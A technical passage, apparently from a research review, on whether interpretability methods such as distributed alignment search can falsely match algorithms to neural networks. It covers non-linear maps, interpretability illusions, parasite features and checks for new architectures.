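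In the last column of the table, the magnitude intervention scores 0.94 on the largest network, even though DAS shows that each position there has its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention can imitate the way the larger networks store tokens. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that a network uses magnitudes. The evidence that the small networks use them also depends on the linear hypotheses failing there.

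Probes gave further support. Neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the whole sequence from the state of the 64-number GRU in one step. Probes that removed one token at a time could decode it, and one designed around the onion idea reached 98% accuracy. A general non-linear tool would therefore have missed this code too, because decoding it required the right kind of non-linearity.

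### How the gates suggested the answer

After their first two hypotheses failed, they got the idea from the GRU's update gate, z, which controls how much of the new input enters the state. In the 1,024-number network, the gates of individual channels close sharply at different points in the sequence. Each channel then keeps what it held at that moment, which gives every position its own group of channels. In the 64-number network, all the gates close gradually and together. A token that arrives when z is 0.5 enters the state at 100 times the scale of one that arrives when z is 0.005, so a token's position determines its magnitude.

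This required modest knowledge of the architecture, because a plot of z is only useful to someone who knows what z does. DAS scored 0.00, which didn't show what to try next. With an unlabelled graph, a person or an AI system might still have noticed a set of values between 0 and 1 that multiply other values and shrink over time, but it is hard to say whether they would have connected this with the failure of DAS.

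### Why any network can match any algorithm

DAS could avoid the linearity assumption by learning non-linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, there is a map under which the network passes every interchange intervention.

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. This holds for text, because one could list every finite string.
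2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that would make the rest of the network produce it.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. The algorithm's variables fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
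5. The network solves the task.

The proof in effect builds an enormous lookup table, one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, a layer can produce only countably many activation vectors, whereas there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give each activation vector a unique number in every new coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the entire input, so it determines the value of any variable in the algorithm.

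Suppose the map has two coordinates and turns the base activations into (17, 17) and the source activations into (42, 42). Replacing the first base coordinate with the source's gives (42, 17), which no input produces, so the map can assign it any unused activation vector. If the algorithm predicts True, the map translates (42, 17) into a vector from which the rest of the network outputs True. An unused vector of this kind is always available because there are uncountably many of them, which follows from the third assumption and the fact that small changes in the activations make only small changes in the output.

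None of this depends on how the network computes its answers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle argued that if almost any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, claims that a system implements a particular computation become trivial.

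The assumptions are fairly mild for transformers. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail when the final layer cannot make some tokens the most likely output, but this seems rare in practice.

The second assumption looks less safe for the recurrent state of a selective model such as Mamba. If a token almost completely erases the old state, two inputs that differ only in the tokens before it could leave practically the same state, and no map could recover the difference. This applies only to the state after that token, since the layer's activations at the earlier tokens would still differ.

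### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They began with the hierarchical equality task and a small three-layer network. Rotations gave the same pattern as in the original DAS experiments: the two comparisons were easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third. With a non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer provided evidence that the network makes the comparisons first and merges them later.

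They then repeated the test on untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% on a task with two possible answers.

The results for language models were more extreme. The experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, but a non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA for models of every size before any training. The two smallest models had lower IIA after training than before.

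A plausible explanation is that the map, rather than the model, computes the order of the names. An untrained model still passes information about the prompt through its layers, though its random weights scramble it. A sufficiently powerful map can compute the order from the scrambled activations and then produce new activations that push the model towards either name. A rotation is much less able to do this because it only changes the axes. Restricting the map to be linear therefore helps to distinguish a variable that the network has already computed from one that could be computed from its activations.

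Checkpoints from the training of the largest model, Pythia-410M, support this reading. The model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Maps with one or two layers matched the algorithm perfectly only later in training. Rotations came close only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed its accuracy on the task. A score of 99% would therefore be evidence about what the model had learned if it came from a rotation, but not if it came from the eight-layer map. Even with a rotation, the evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task.

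Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers will miss codes like the one in the small GRUs if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow complex maps, they will find algorithms in networks that don't implement them.

### How much the theorem matters in practice

One reply is that a map may exist without being learnable. The map in the proof needs perfect information about the network and its activations, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained maps on prompts with one set of names and tested them on prompts with different names, IIA was low. In the equality task, no map, linear or non-linear, achieved an IIA above about 50% for the algorithm that carries forward the first object's identity. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the object's identity and that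 the non-linear map was too small to use it.

This reply is only partly convincing. The maps for the untrained Pythia models generalised to new prompts as long as the names were familiar, so ordinary held-out data would not have exposed the problem. But the failure on new names suggests a stricter test that researchers can apply to any architecture.

The checkpoints suggest another reply, which is to measure the complexity of the map. If simpler maps suffice as training proceeds, training makes the relevant information easier to read. If a variable needs an eight-layer map before training but only a one-layer map afterwards, its encoding has changed, even if we never find it with a rotation.

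Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are inclined to say that even a contrived map shows a form of implementation, since it lets a researcher control the network systematically. But they deny that every such implementation is explanatory. In their view, a good explanation helps predict what the network will do with untried inputs. A map that uses information the way the network does might help with this, but a lookup table is very unlikely to. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, for instance when a question about a price range switches to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

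They also expect that the right restriction on maps could differ markedly between kinds of systems and tasks, so the choice remains open for a new architecture.

### Evidence from pretrained language models

When they wrote, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. The GRUs were small and trained on one artificial task. Another well-known candidate for non-linear storage was a GPT-style model trained on the board game Othello. A first study found a non-linear representation of the board, but later researchers found a linear one when they labelled each square as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. A variable can therefore look non-linear because researchers defined it differently from how the network uses it.

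Later research has strengthened the case for curved representations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days of the week formed a loop in calendar order, and ages formed an open curve. They did the same for the model's output probabilities and compared distances between answers in the two spaces. For ages, distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.999 with distances along the output curve, whereas straight-line distances between activations correlated at only 0.36. For months, the figures were 0.89 and 0.53.

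They then moved the activations gradually from one answer to another. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they followed a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any day. This is unsurprising, because if seven days are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only about 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies.

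A circular representation of the days of the week is a problem for steering, which often moves activations part of the way along a straight line and so off the circle. It is less of a problem for DAS, because a circle lies in a plane and a plane is a linear subspace. An interchange intervention can replace the values in the whole plane at once, changing Monday to Thursday without passing through the points between them. Geiger and colleagues therefore count earlier findings about multi-dimensional features as linear. Onion representations are harder for DAS because several variables share every direction.

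*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a non-linear feature that affects whether two chat models refuse requests. A linear map trained with the same objective had almost no effect. Given the results on untrained models, any claim of this kind also needs a test of the same non-linear map on a network that cannot have the feature. The non-linear versions of DAS that Arad and colleagues describe, which improved the scores for facts about cities, need the same test.

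Researchers also continue to find new variables with linear maps. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that, when models compared measurements, DAS located one subspace for the difference between the numbers and another for the difference between the units, and that changing them could alter the models' decisions. *Parasite Features* (2026) recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, but warns that the added expressiveness makes spurious causal pathways more likely.

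### Whether a new design would store information linearly

There is little direct evidence on this, so the case on each side is mostly argument.

One reason to expect linear storage is that layers read the residual stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, so each number they compute begins as a weighted sum. If two layers write different facts along perpendicular directions, a later layer can read one fact with a single weighted sum and ignore the other. Reading an onion representation takes several steps, because the network has to identify and remove the onion's outer layers first. The output scores are weighted sums of the final vector, so a network has to put its answer into a linear form by then. Sutter and colleagues also cite an argument that next-token prediction, together with the way models normalise their activations, favours linear storage of some features.

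Mamba also has a residual stream and linear readouts, and the results so far fit the argument. Steering and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's edits to name representations both worked in Mamba using only vector addition and subtraction. Linear maps should therefore be a reasonable first choice between the blocks of any architecture with a residual stream, and near the output of almost any network.

The argument is weaker inside a block, where gates multiply values and so make some non-linear codes easy to read. Suppose two channels each hold 1 or −1, and what matters is whether they match. Multiplying them gives 1 if they do and −1 if they don't, so a gate can compute the answer in one step. But no single direction separates the matching pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the others, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A researcher could swap both channels together, but that would also copy anything else they store.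 One could object that the network has not computed the match until it multiplies the channels, in which case DAS should find nothing before that point. In a network full of gates, it may often be unclear whether a variable is already stored or about to be computed.

Fixed-size states could also encourage non-linear storage, because a GRU has to fit all nine tokens into one vector and a transformer does not. Csordás and colleagues estimate that a network with a separate direction for each symbol at each position would need about 300 directions, compared with 30 for an onion. This is consistent with the table, where the linear hypothesis for single tokens fails when the state has 256 numbers and works when it has 512.

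Lack of space can't fully explain this, because the control networks had equally small states and stored the positions linearly. Unlike the other networks, they did not receive their own outputs. Peeling an onion depends on that feedback, which identifies the token to remove. Language models of any architecture normally receive their own outputs when generating text, so this condition would often hold in a new design too.

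State-space models can store tokens at different scales, which is another ingredient of onion representations. If the state shrinks to a tenth of its size at each token, then after three tokens the first has a scale of 0.01, the second 0.1 and the third 1. This reverses the earlier example, so the latest token has the largest scale. Mamba can vary how much each channel shrinks, so it doesn't have to store tokens this way. Csordás and colleagues have some reason to think that onion representations can arise in state-space models and transformers, but they didn't test either architecture.

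Large models also seem unlikely to use onion representations much. An onion suits a network that reads items back in order or in reverse order, but it is a poor way to store many facts when the network may have to retrieve any one of them next. Small gated networks don't always use onions either. The GRU in the PLOT experiments had an even smaller state, and DAS still located the carries in its additions.

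Small design details could also matter. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses mathematically how the choice of non-linear function affects the representations a network learns. With erf, an S-shaped function, the representations were close to those of a purely linear network, and in a certain limit they were identical. With functions of the ReLU type, which treat positive and negative inputs differently, they were very different from the linear network's. If this holds beyond the simplified networks of the theory, two designs with the same overall layout could differ in how well linear maps work on them.

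### Measurements that would decide it

The repeat task is a good first test because it takes little compute and has already produced both linear and nonlinear storage. Researchers could use it to train transformers, state-space models, looped models and any new design, each with several state sizes, and apply all three interventions from the GRU study. They should train each network both with and without its own outputs as inputs. This would show at what size linear storage appears in each architecture, and whether feedback affects storage outside GRUs.

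For a network trained on ordinary text, researchers need IIA scores for a series of maps of increasing complexity, on both the trained network and an untrained copy, rather than a single score. The figures in this example are invented and assume a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Map | IIA on the trained network | IIA on an untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 60 | 50 |
| Non-linear, one layer | 95 | 55 |
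| Non-linear, eight layers | 100 | 100 |

The eight-layer map has the highest score but provides no evidence that the network has learned the variable, because it scores just as well on an untrained copy. The one-layer map is the most informative, with a gap of 40 points between the trained and untrained networks. This pattern would suggest that the network has learned the variable and stores it in a mildly non-linear way. The gap should also hold for names or symbols that the researchers did not use to train the map. An untrained copy is an imperfect control, since training could make many kinds of information easier to read, including information the network never uses for the task.

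*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three further safeguards. The map should assign separate parts of the network to separate variables. The evaluation should penalise maps that omit a real causal influence. Researchers should also change several variables at once, because checks on one variable at a time can miss interactions. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem of contrived maps but do not eliminate it.

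To learn which design features affect how well rotations work, researchers could train otherwise identical networks with and without residual additions or gates, and compare the results at each site. They should test the recurrent state separately from the residual stream, and values both before and after each gate. If rotations worked between blocks but not in the state, a team studying a similar design would know that a failed linear search of the state is only weak evidence that the variable is absent.

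## Interventions that pass the test for the wrong reason

Linear maps can also match an algorithm that the network does not implement, though they are less likely to do so than non-linear maps. A patch along a single direction can change the output just as the algorithm predicts even when the network does not use that direction, or uses it for something else. Someone studying an unfamiliar architecture would have to recognise such a false success without earlier findings about the architecture's parts.

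### A patch that opens its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The input affects the output only through h3. The value of h1 changes with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing h2 could change the output, but h2 is 0 for every input.

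Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h1 or h2 alone leaves the output at 1. The two runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, so patching along the diagonal between h1 and h2 splits the difference equally and adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output although h3 is unchanged. Yet replacing both h1 and h2 gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so a larger patch that contains the successful direction leaves the output unchanged.

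Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they found one in GPT-2 small. To complete a sentence with the right name, the model has to represent whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction that represents this position. They searched the residual stream after layer 8, and also the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the other name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average gives the other name the higher logit, as intended.

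| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

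The MLP widens its input to 3,072 numbers, and an output matrix then reduces them to 768. The matrix therefore maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero, and these dimensions, called its null space, have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in the null space, most of the direction's effect disappeared, so that part had served the same purpose as h1 in the tiny network.

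The problem did not show up on test sentences with different names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. These MLPs might instead contain two genuine subspaces whose effects cancel out. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out in any one layer, but they find it implausible that it happens in every layer.

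In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a patch along one direction of an MLP is nearly equivalent to a ROME edit. An edit can therefore insert a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored that fact. This may explain why the best places to edit often differ from those that patching identifies.

The researchers confirmed that the direction in the residual stream was genuine with two checks that required already knowing about the circuit's name mover heads. Together, later components read every part of the residual stream, so there is no null space to remove. The researchers instead removed the part of the direction that the three name mover heads ignore. They also computed which direction most shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random vectors.

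The check on the MLP needs much less knowledge. Anyone with the program can find a matrix that shortens a vector and compute its null space. Mamba's blocks double the width of the vector before an output matrix narrows it again, so at least half the dimensions of the space just before that matrix have no effect. The check is harder when the next step is a gate or another non-linear function, because the directions that have no effect can vary from input to input.

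### Whether relying on a null space is a fault

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and this variation need not avoid the null space of the next step, so a direction that the network uses can lie partly in that space.

Their example is h3 in the copying network, which everyone agrees is a genuine direction. Removing the part of h3 that lies in the null space leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so the check would reject h3.

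But this number depends on leaving the vector short. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling to that length gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but it removes it. Their example still counts against the check, because the false diagonal direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. Removing the null space therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

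Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The model answers about 92% of the prompts correctly, and the MLP direction flips only 4.2% of its answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit measure can show a large effect when behaviour hardly changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% and the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same task, so three effects of this size would together flip the answer.

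Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed a recalled fact, for instance from Paris to Rome. This experiment is easier to fault because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to produce one particular answer and that nobody tested the directions on other facts.

Both teams found the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, so they disagree mainly about how to describe the MLP. Makelov and colleagues concede that their label assumes that MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units. If they rotate the hidden values of the copying network, the false direction takes the place of h3 and looks genuine. They defend the assumption for transformers by citing many studies in which heads and MLPs do different jobs. A new architecture would have no such studies, so it would be harder to tell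 whether a direction like this was false.

### Activations outside the normal range

The successful patch in the copying network produced the hidden values (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that interventions often produce activations like this. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Almost any shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes has pairs of points that cause this. In the paper's tests on real models, three methods, including Boundless DAS on Alpaca, all moved activations away from their normal distribution.

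Moving activations outside their normal range is harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect later steps. It can mislead researchers if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden unit outputs a + b − c − d when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four.

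A common intervention to turn B into A adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Applied to (0, 0, 1, 0), it gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then outputs A as intended, but only because the intervention makes the unit output 0.5, and that unit is inactive on all real inputs. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so a researcher who tested only contexts that produce A would miss this side effect.

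The paper reduces these departures by adding a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. On Alpaca, a small weight on this term brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On artificial data, alignments trained this way also transferred better to classes absent from their training data.

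Measuring the distance from normal activations requires only a sample of ordinary runs, so it works on any architecture. But the paper offers no general way to tell a harmful departure from a harmless one, and an intervention that stays closer to normal can still activate a part of the network that is usually silent.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes a false success that can occur even when the patched activations look normal. A language model that handles English grammar writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". It also represents whether the subject is a man or a woman, because this determines the pronoun. The subject's gender does not affect whether the verb is singular or plural, but a linear map can connect gender to verb number, so that copying "woman" from the source run makes the model more likely to write "are".

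The map needs a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs by some property, and a steering direction, along which moving the activations changes the output. The paper calls the result a parasite feature if the network itself processes the two independently. For a patch of one coordinate, any invertible linear map gives

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) × w

where r is the direction from which the patch reads, and w is the vector along which it writes. In a parasite feature, r is the discriminative direction, and w has a large component along the steering direction.

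In an invented example, sentences about men lie between −1.2 and −1 on the gender direction, and sentences about women between 1 and 1.2. All of them lie at −3 on the number direction. The model writes a singular verb when the number value is below −2 and a plural verb when it is above 2. The map multiplies the gender difference between source and base by 4 and adds the result to the base's number value. If the base is about a man and the source is about a woman, the difference is at least 2, so the number value rises from −3 to at least 5 and the verb becomes plural. If both are about men, the difference is at most 0.2, so the number value rises to at most −2.2 and the verb stays singular.

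The paper proves that a suitable map exists under three conditions.

1. Some direction separates the two kinds of input, with a gap between them.
2. Some direction steers the output, so that the network behaves one way beyond a threshold on one side and the other way beyond the opposite threshold.
3. The two directions do not lie along the same line, and each kind of input is tightly clustered compared with the gap. One multiplier must be large enough to push every activation across the threshold when the source is of the other kind, but too small to do so when the source is of the same kind.

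In the example, any multiplier between 2.5 and 5 works. The conditions do not require the network to connect the two directions, so the algorithm can pass the test for every pair of inputs without describing what the network does. This is more worrying than the theorem about non-linear maps, because the construction is simple enough for gradient descent to find.

### Gender, verbs and the carried 1

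The experiments use a map slightly more flexible than the one in standard DAS. It rotates the whole activation vector, applies a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and patches one of them. In Pythia-1B, the researchers trained this intervention on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. The trained intervention had a strong effect on new sentences in many layers, although the model has no such rule.

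The other experiment looked for the carried 1 when Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. People had seriously proposed this variable, but rotations had failed to isolate it. The more flexible map succeeded at layer 20, and a researcher who looked only at its accuracy would probably have concluded that Llama uses a carry variable stored there.

When the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace, however, Llama still answered 98.8% of the additions correctly, down from 99.1%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average. Llama therefore does not depend on this subspace to add. The subspace may still play a minor role, since removing it lowered accuracy slightly more than removing random ones did. It might also play a larger role that other parts of the network compensated for when it was removed.

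They also plotted the intervention landscape by moving prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recording how the output changed. Additions with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal. The output changed along the other diagonal, and both clusters lay in the region where it didn't change. For comparison, they plotted the subject's grammatical number in Pythia-1B, a genuine variable that controls the verb form. Each cluster lay inside the region that produces its verb form.

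The most persuasive evidence came from training the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by the wrong amount. The researchers did this for each whole number from 1 to 9, although a carry in addition adds 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. Since the method can also make the carry add 3, its success in making the carry add 10 provides little evidence.

In another test, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The map made the topic, food or entertainment, control the classification, and on new words it multiplied the odds of the chosen label by about 37. It also changed the odds when the base and the source had the same topic, which intervening on a clean variable would not do.

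These results don't show that Llama lacks a carry variable, because it might store one non-linearly. There is also no exact definition of when two directions inside a network are independent. For gender and verb number, we can rely on English grammar, where the two are independent. A carry is related to the tens digit, so the conclusion about the carry depends on the ablation, the landscape and the nonsense targets.

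### How far this affects standard DAS

Standard DAS uses rotations, which have to read and write along the same direction and can't multiply the difference. *Parasite Features* also proves a version of the theorem for rotations, but under stricter conditions. The inputs' distance from the centre along the discriminative direction must exceed the sum of the furthest natural activation and the threshold on the steering direction. In the example above, sentences about men and women would have to lie more than 5 from the centre on the gender direction, instead of 1. Each kind of input must also vary little along both directions.

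The table shows which map each result used. "Flexible" means the rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, and the odds are for the best layer.

| Result | Rotation | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Name order in an MLP of GPT-2 small | False direction, flips 4.2% of answers | Not tested |
| Gender controls the verb, Pythia-1B | Some effect, less consistent | Strong effect |
| Gender controls the verb, Qwen2-1.5B | Odds × 8 | Odds × 17 |
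| Gender controls the verb, GPT-2 Medium | Odds × 13 | Odds × 12 |
| Carried 1, Llama-3.1 8B | Fails | Succeeds, probably a parasite |

Rotations therefore give only some protection. The most important exception for standard DAS is GPT-2 Medium, where a plain rotation did as well as the flexible map on a rule that English doesn't have. *Parasite Features* does not establish whether the rotation had also found a parasite.

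The risk of passing for the wrong reason is greatest when a rotation fails and the researcher tries a more flexible map. That would be a reasonable step on an architecture that might not store its variables linearly, but in Llama it falsely identified a carry variable.

### Several explanations can pass at once

A match can also mislead when other explanations match equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour and several interpretations of a single circuit. They also found multiple algorithms that matched the same network, and multiple subspaces that matched the same algorithm. The two sets of important heads in Mamba-2 suggest that larger networks can also have more than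 one plausible circuit.

This problem, called non-identifiability, differs from parasitism because several matches might all describe something real, while a parasite can be wrong even if it is the only match anyone finds. But parasites do increase the number of matches, since any suitable pair of directions can produce a parasite.

The choice of inputs can also hide a wrong explanation. The blog post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model with two inputs that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. The model uses one and ignores the other. An abstraction in which the ignored input is the cause passes every test on these inputs, but makes a wrong prediction when the inputs are 0 and 1. A commenter suggests adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author replies that the predictions would then be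 right but the account of the mechanism would still be wrong.

More test data of the same kind would never reveal this mistake. To find it, a researcher has to separate features that usually occur together, which requires some idea of which ones the network might fail to distinguish. In the gender example, the false rule would look plausible if every test sentence about a woman also had a plural verb.

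### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a method for finding the inputs on which a partly successful explanation holds. They connect two inputs if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted output in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. To test whether the groups reflect a real difference or an accident of the sample, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

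In one experiment, GPT-2 small was fine-tuned to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3". Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a site in layer 7 that matched the final answer with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The inputs on which it worked were mainly those where "o1 and o2" was false. On those inputs the answer equals o3, so a site that stored only o3 could match the final answer. This suggested "o1 and o2" as a missing variable, and repeating the procedure on that variable recovered the rest of the algorithm.

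Another experiment gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements about who filled what with which liquid, then asked about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last. Selecting only new inputs that asked about those four statements gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting them with a classifier that used features of the model's activations gave 98%. Pîslar and colleagues also assigned inputs to different algorithms, but had no rule for assigning new inputs.

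High scores within a group can be weaker evidence than they seem. An alignment in Llama for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping one English-speaking city's language for another's should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also score well within that group. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

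The method needs a task and a proposed variable, but no knowledge of the architecture. It helps explain partial matches, but it would not expose a parasite that works on nearly every input, because those inputs would all fall into one large, well-connected group.

### What each check can catch

The table compares the checks that a researcher could apply to a high IIA.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Prior knowledge |
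|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace | The network doesn't need it for the task | A backup can hide a real role; a parasite may include a direction that the task needs for another reason | None of the mechanism or architecture, but the network must be able to do the task |
| Plot the intervention landscape | Inputs separate along one direction and outputs change along another | Structure outside the plotted dimensions | None of the architecture; a known genuine variable helps for comparison |
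| Test held-out inputs | The map memorised particular names or pairs | Parasites and false MLP directions that generalise | Which properties to vary, so some idea of rival mechanisms |
| Locate the variable again by another method | The first site is incomplete or not the only one | Errors that both methods share | A method with different assumptions, which often comes from knowing the architecture |
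| Patch the whole component | A direction works only when separated from the rest of the activation | A whole residual stream near the output passes on almost any task | A sensible choice of component |
| Measure distance from normal activations | The patch puts the network into an unnatural state | Parasites that land among normal activations | None |
| Train the map on nonsense targets | The map can connect the variable to almost any output | A false match that happens to work only for the proposed target | Which effects would make no sense for the task |

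Researchers can use most of these checks to guard against false successes in an unfamiliar architecture, because the checks don't require knowing what the parts of the network do. Someone with only the program, the weights and a clear description of the task could have rejected the carry in Llama using ablation, the landscape and nonsense targets. They could also have become suspicious of the MLP direction in GPT-2 by patching the whole MLP.

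An ablation that lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points is hard to interpret, because the ablated component may matter little or backups may have compensated for its loss. In a recurrent network, the researcher would also have to remove the subspace from the state at every time step, since the network could write the value again after a single removal. Researchers have some experience of how much compensation to expect in transformers. The demonstrations behind the table all used transformers or toy networks, so nobody yet knows how often the checks give the wrong result in other networks.

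Of the checks in the table, nonsense targets are probably the best place to start, because the researcher already has the training code and only has to change the labels. If the map fits nonsense labels as easily as those from the hypothesis, its success is little evidence about the network, whatever the architecture. A second localisation is valuable but harder to arrange, because two searches by gradient descent on the same labels could both find the same spurious solution. Makelov and colleagues had an independent method for the residual stream of GPT-2 small only because earlier work had explained the name mover heads.

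### A test of the checks themselves

To learn whether these checks are enough, researchers would need to try them on networks when they already know whether each network uses a given variable. They could train pairs of small networks on the same task. One network in each pair would be trained to respond correctly to changes in the variable, so that it uses it. The other would be trained to solve the task with an algorithm that doesn't use the variable, while a temporary extra output learned to predict it. Deleting the extra output after training should leave the variable easy to read from the activations but irrelevant to the network's answer. These are ideal conditions for an intervention to pass the test for the wrong reason.

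They would then fit rotations and more flexible maps to every network and keep only the maps with an IIA above 95% on new inputs, so that nobody could use the score to tell which matches were false. The networks should include transformers, state-space models and an architecture found by automated search, and some should contain backup copies of the variable.

A separate team would set its thresholds on the transformers, where it could see the right answers. It would then apply the same thresholds to the other networks, for which it would receive only the program, the weights, the task and the fitted maps. The study would report the share of false matches the team accepted and the share of genuine matches it rejected. If the team accepted none of 60 false matches, its true rate of accepting them would probably be below 5%.

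If the team did about as well on the unfamiliar networks as on the transformers, the checks would not depend on experience with one architecture. If the team accepted many more false matches on the unfamiliar networks, or avoided them only by rejecting most of the genuine variables, a high IIA on a new architecture would remain weak evidence even after passing every check in the table.
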